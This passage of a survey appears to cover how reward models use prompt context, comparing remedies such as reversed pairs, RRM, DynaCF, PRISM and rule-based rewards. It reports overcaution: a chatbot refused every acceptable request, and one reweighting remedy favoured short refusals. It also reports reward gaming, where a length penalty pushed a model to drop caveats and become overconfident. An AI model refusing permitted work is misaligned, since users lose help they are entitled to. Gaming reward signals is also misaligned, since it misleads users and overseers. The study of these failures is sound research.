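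Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples from UltraFeedback and the training portion of their reversal dataset. This raised accuracy with explicit criteria from 86.7% to 98.5%, in addition to the large gain on new scenarios mentioned earlier.

The fine-tuned model still followed an instruction to prefer bad answers poorly. With that instruction, it agreed with 51.8% of the human preferences from Chatbot Arena, down from 64.8% before fine-tuning. Following the instruction fully would have lowered agreement to about 23%. The training contexts were reasonable requests, such as one for a formal and professional tone, so the training generalized only partly to this unusual instruction. The dataset is also synthetic, mostly English and limited to single-turn conversations.

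Reversed pairs can even make a reward model less accurate. Mao and colleagues took a random half of the pairs in SHP, an open preference dataset, and added a copy of each with a request for the shortest or longest possible response, which reversed the label. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 52.0% when trained on the original data and 46.4% with the copies added. Its accuracy on reasoning fell from 49.0% to 36.5%. Both averages are close to guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a competent reward model would react.

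The harm probably arose because the reward model could predict every reversed label by comparing a response's length with the added instruction, which is much easier than learning what made people prefer the original winner. The model did not tie even this rule firmly to the instruction, since the prompt-free part of its reward came to favour the responses that had originally lost.

Pitis and colleagues used contexts that reversed preferences for thousands of different reasons, so no single response feature could explain the labels. Thousands of pairs that reuse the same two added sentences cover only two new contexts. Developers who build reversed pairs therefore need to vary the reason for the reversal as well as the topic. The same applies to remedies for over-refusal, such as the harmless requests built from refusal triggers, which supply missing contexts as example answers.

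### Responses borrowed from other prompts

RRM, the method that separates contextual signals from context-free artifacts, widens coverage without collecting new judgments. It pairs a prompt with responses written for other prompts. If only one of two responses was written for the prompt, RRM labels that one as preferred, and if neither was, it labels them a tie. A reward model that always favours lists cannot fit a tie between an irrelevant list and an irrelevant paragraph.

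In a comparison by Mao and colleagues, RRM raised the RewardBench accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 72% to 77%. But the borrowed responses mainly teach the model to recognize relevance. The "kill" example requires training on pairs of relevant answers whose ranking depends on the user, which the borrowed responses don't provide. The ties also discourage preferences that are justified whatever the prompt, such as preferring fluent text to garbled text.

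Refusals are a particular problem for RRM. "I can't help with that" may be a good answer to a harmful request even if it was written for another one, but RRM treats it as irrelevant. When Lu and colleagues trained their own version of RRM with a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench rose from 82.9% to 91.4%, but accuracy on the safety part fell from 89.7% to 81.0%. The treatment of refusals may explain this fall, though some of it may have come from changes they had to make to the method because the Bradley-Terry loss has no natural way to represent a tie.

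### Supplying the missing context

More pairs of the same kind do not help when the deciding fact is missing from the record. Pitis and colleagues propose dividing the task into two steps: identify the context, then judge the responses in that context. If *c* is the true context and *ĉ* the inferred one, the error in the predicted reward gap is at most

|true gap in c − predicted gap in c| + |predicted gap in c − predicted gap in ĉ|.

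The first term measures how well the reward model judges when it knows the context. The second measures how much its prediction shifts when it infers the wrong context. Suppose a user with a frozen program asks "How do I kill it?" and the true gap is +3 in favour of the terminal command. A reward model might predict +2.5 for a frozen program and −3 for a neighbour's dog. If it infers that the user means the dog, the bound is 0.5 + 5.5 = 6. Nearly all of that comes from the wrong inference, so better judgments about frozen programs would hardly help.

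Context can sometimes be inferred from a person's other choices. Pitis and colleagues tested this on the five invented users that GPT-4 Turbo had played. They had GPT-4 Turbo infer a profile of each user from some of that user's choices. Without a profile, their fine-tuned reward model agreed with 52.8% of the labels on average. Agreement rose to 63.7% with a profile based on two choices and 76.2% with one based on 32, compared with 80.3% for the true profile. Real people are less consistent than a language model playing a role, so inferring their profiles would probably require more choices.

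Adding context to training examples doesn't always serve this purpose. Inoculation prompting also adds context, but to keep an unwanted behaviour tied to it.

### Choosing which pairs to learn from

The remaining remedies for the reward model keep the same data but change how training uses it. Mao and colleagues prioritize pairs that a context-free preference would not rank correctly. At each step, their method estimates the prompt-free reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses by rescoring both under other prompts. It trains on the pairs with small or negative gaps and returns the others to the pool, to be considered again a limited number of times.

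Suppose the longer answer wins in 80% of pairs, as in one of the paper's test datasets. A reward model soon learns to favour length, and the prompt-free gap becomes large for those pairs. The method then concentrates on the other 20%, which the length rule gets wrong. On that dataset, prioritizing raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. It also recovered most of the accuracy lost to the reversed length preferences, raising it from 46.4% to 51.6%.

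The gains were larger with ordinary data. On 300,000 pairs from a public collection, prioritizing raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 72% to 82%, five points above RRM, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 66% to 75%. When a reward model trained on SHP was used to choose the best of 32 responses, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.7% with prioritizing, compared with 35.8% after standard training.

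The method assumes that a strong context-free preference is suspect. When the preference is sound, the pairs that contradict it are often labelling errors, and prioritizing those pairs gives the errors more influence.

DynaCF, from Liu and colleagues, gives less weight to pairs that the reward model seems to rank by their surface. Simple rules rewrite the chosen response to change its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. The method measures how much the reward gap changes and adds a penalty if the preference flips. If *s* is the resulting sensitivity, the pair's weight is

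max(0.1, 1 − s).

A pair whose gap moves by 0.3 on average, with no flips, keeps 70% of its weight. On the hard part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion one, while accuracy on easy items barely changed. When the researchers computed the weights once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the hard part, worse than with no reweighting. At that point, the model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the method is meant to detect.

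DynaCF holds the prompt fixed, so it cannot detect whether a surface feature suits the request. If a user asks for a numbered list and one response is better because it is numbered, removing the numbers should change the reward, but DynaCF would still give that pair less weight.

### Rewarding a connection to the prompt

Lu and colleagues use the decoder described earlier, which estimates a representation of the prompt from the response. They add its error to the Bradley-Terry loss:

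loss = −log sigmoid(reward gap + k × (error for chosen − error for rejected)).

Suppose the reward gap is 1, and the chosen response is so much closer to the prompt that the second term is −1. The loss is then the same as for an undecided pair, so training keeps widening the gap. The reward model therefore learns larger gaps where the chosen response reflects the prompt more clearly. In their analysis, the resulting reward is the ordinary reward minus *k* times the decoder's error.

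Overall RewardBench accuracy for the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. In a separate test that paired a long, on-topic answer with a long answer that drifted slightly, the reward model picked the on-topic one 50.0% of the time after ordinary training and 64.2% with the new loss. When the reward model selected among eight candidate responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%.

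A response can be on topic and still be false or harmful. Safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even with the correction switched off for pairs in which the preferred response looked much more off-topic than the rejected one. The method improves one use of context, which is checking that an answer addresses the question. It does not help with the drug's maximum dose, where the same answer is equally on topic for the nurse and the patient in crisis.

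### Making rewards ignore named features

Invariance methods are meant to stop the reward from depending on features that should not matter. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, which measures some features, such as length, with simple rules and others, such as sycophancy, with GPT-4o. One part of PRISM's loss penalizes the squared correlation between the reward and each feature across a batch. Another part adjusts the required reward gap between two responses according to how similar they are in those features.

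With a model based on Llama 3, PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for a standard reward model of the same size. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, and its rewards were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy. However, it scored 46.9% on the hard part of RM-Bench, below the 50% expected from guessing. The measured features also included a rating of helpfulness, a quality that a reward model should normally reward.

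Zero correlation is an odd target if the right length depends on the prompt. The earlier reward model correctly favours the longer answer only when the user wants detail. It incurs no penalty if requests for detail and for one sentence are equally common, but it is penalised if two-thirds of users want detail. The penalty therefore depends on the mix of requests in the batch, not on whether the reward model handles each one correctly.

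*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that doesn't require naming the features in advance. CausalRM divides the model's hidden representation into a causal part, which determines the reward, and a non-causal part. A second scorer is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and the representation is trained to make that scorer fail. The two parts together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.

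A shortcut also predicts the training labels. If "kill" appears only in rejected responses, the objective favors putting the word in the causal part. Showing that the word is irrelevant in software questions requires information beyond those labels, such as a reversed pair, a list of suspect features or a written rule.

### Written rules

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a case at OpenAI that closely matches the argument about sparse coverage. They trained a reward model on human safety labels and used it to train a chatbot, which then refused every acceptable request in their evaluation. They traced the problem to the reward model's training data, where the comparisons for acceptable requests contained too few refusals with low ratings. Annotators were told to collect varied responses, but the data still did not teach the reward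 model that refusing a safe request was bad.

The researchers repaired the data, and also developed an alternative that does not pass the rules through preference labels. A policy first sorts each request by the kind of response it needs: compliance, a brief refusal, or a gentler refusal for someone at risk of self-harm. A language model then grades simple statements about the response, such as "contains an apology", "refuses" or "is judgmental". The total reward is

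reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability that the statement is true).

To set the weights, the researchers generated good and bad responses to about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the rules. For each pair, training minimizes

max(0, 1 + total reward of worse response − total reward of better response),

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

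Suppose a reward model scores a refusal of the Python question 2 points above the correct command. If the rules for acceptable requests subtract 1.5 points for refusing and add 1.5 for complying, the command wins by 1 point, even though the reward model itself still scores the refusal higher.

The researchers compared three chatbots in a blind evaluation. The last column combines the other two into a single score, their harmonic mean.

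| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

Training with the rules made the chatbot a little less safe but led to far fewer false refusals. In another experiment, adding the rules to the overcautious reward model reduced over-refusal by 16%. The chatbot trained with rules answered 99.5% of prompts from XSTest, which includes the Python question, while the one trained with human labels answered 95.5%.

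A rule-based reward depends on context only as far as the policy's categories do. If an automatic classifier puts the Python question among requests for violence, the rules reward refusing it. The grader's size also matters. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%, and chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more acceptable requests.

OpenAI's later safe-completions training judges the output, so it relies less on sorting requests. An alarming verb in a request to stop a program then matters less, because the command in the answer is harmless. But the same output can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, so a grader that looked only at the output would reintroduce a context-free rule. OpenAI restored some of that context by training GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with flagged users.

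### Rules and reasons

People who write rules still have to foresee the relevant contexts. Mu and colleagues found that, for users at risk of self-harm, some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere. A rule could require a local number, but that would not help someone who cannot safely make a call. Giving the reason for the rule, such as "the person must be able to reach help", would cover both cases.

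Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude explains the reasons behind most of its guidance so that Claude can apply that reasoning to new cases, but it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

The best evidence that this helps comes from two earlier results by Kutasov and colleagues. Blackmail fell after training on constitution documents and stories, and rewriting ethical advice to fit the constitution also helped. These results suggest that explained principles can carry over to unfamiliar contexts. But neither experiment compared the same guidance with and without its reasons, so better examples or more relevant text could account for some of the benefit. Both results also concern language models. A reward model or AI judge that reads the reasons might apply them equally well, but the experiments did not test this.

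### When removing one bias strengthens another

Many of these remedies try to remove a known bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that this can shift optimization pressure onto another bias. Because undesirable features tend to be correlated with one another and with quality, a language model that can no longer earn reward through one may rely more on the others.

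An experiment with a small Llama model and a Skywork reward model demonstrated the effect. During reinforcement learning, the researchers subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. At the highest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers to factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of which answers were correct.

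Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the decline. Expressions of doubt add length, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a model trained to be brief can raise its reward by dropping caveats. Sycophancy did not change significantly, although it might in other settings. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

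A change to the reward can thus look successful on a fixed set of responses and fail once a language model optimizes against it. A simple case shows why. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features follow a joint normal distribution among the initial language model's responses. If developers remove a reward for length with weight *g*, the average value of any other feature after training changes by

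−(g/β) × covariance of that feature with length,

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The table applies this to four language models with invented covariances, taking g/β as 1 and giving length a variance of 1. Average length falls by 1 in every row.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
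| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model and correction, and the covariances are properties of the language model, so a benchmark that scores a fixed set of responses would give the same result for every row. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed only from a fixed set of responses can distinguish these four outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every response. Measuring quality and the other features in the language model's own responses, with and without the correction, can distinguish them.

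They also surveyed 30 published remedies, including RRM and PRISM, and found none with enough evidence that it had removed a bias cleanly. Five lowered quality in at least one reported or repeated test. Twelve improved the language model's responses, but their tests did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. Tests of the other thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on quality.

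One remedy in the survey introduced a new bias toward over-refusal. Its developers reweighted preference pairs to improve a reward model's score on RM-Bench, but the model came to favour short refusals of harmless requests. Its accuracy on one group of easy safety items fell by 44 points, which the developers traced to giving less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

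One published correction for length bias estimates the average relationship between length and reward and subtracts it, regardless of context. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the overall correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter answers. On school maths problems, all five favoured longer answers, so opposite errors in different contexts had cancelled out in the average.

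A method by Bu and colleagues avoids this by learning how much weight to give length for each prompt. After reinforcement learning, a model trained with this method was compared with one given standard training. An AI judge preferred the first model's answers in 37% of comparisons and the standard model's in 28%, although the first model's answers were shorter. The comparison covers only one training run and did not measure other biases.

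The proof shows that substitution can happen without a benchmark detecting it, but not that it usually does. The main experiment used one small language model. The criticism applies most clearly to remedies that penalize a named feature. A varied set of reversed pairs gives the reward model evidence about when each feature matters, which should leave fewer correlated shortcuts to exploit. Some may still remain, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy would reveal only changes in those three features.

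### What better benchmark scores show

Most of the gains above were measured on RewardBench or RM-Bench, where a reward model can score higher without using context more. For example, a model that became better at recognizing sound arithmetic from the response alone would do better on both. In the results from Lu and colleagues, accuracy rose by 7 points on reasoning but fell slightly on ordinary chat and safety. The DynaCF gains came from holding the prompt fixed and making the reward less sensitive to style.

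A reward model can also get much better at using context while these scores barely change. Fine-tuning on reversed pairs raised Mistral RM's accuracy on scenarios by 21 points. The same fine-tuning had the following effect on standard benchmarks without added context.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| HHH, on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 89.1% | 88.7% |
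| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% | 77.2% |

In most of the response pairs behind these scores, one response is better under any likely reading of the prompt, so reading the prompt more carefully does little to raise a reward model's score. Judged by these scores alone, the fine-tuning would seem to have achieved very little.

There is more reason to expect prioritized training to increase the use of context, because it selects pairs that a context-free preference ranks wrongly. Mao and colleagues also found that it shifted the reward gaps towards the prompt-related part in their constructed datasets. But they measured that shift with the same decomposition that guided the training. A more independent test would score the same responses under prompts that reverse the preference, before and after training. Among the remedies for reward models described here, only fine-tuning on reversed pairs has results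 from such a test.
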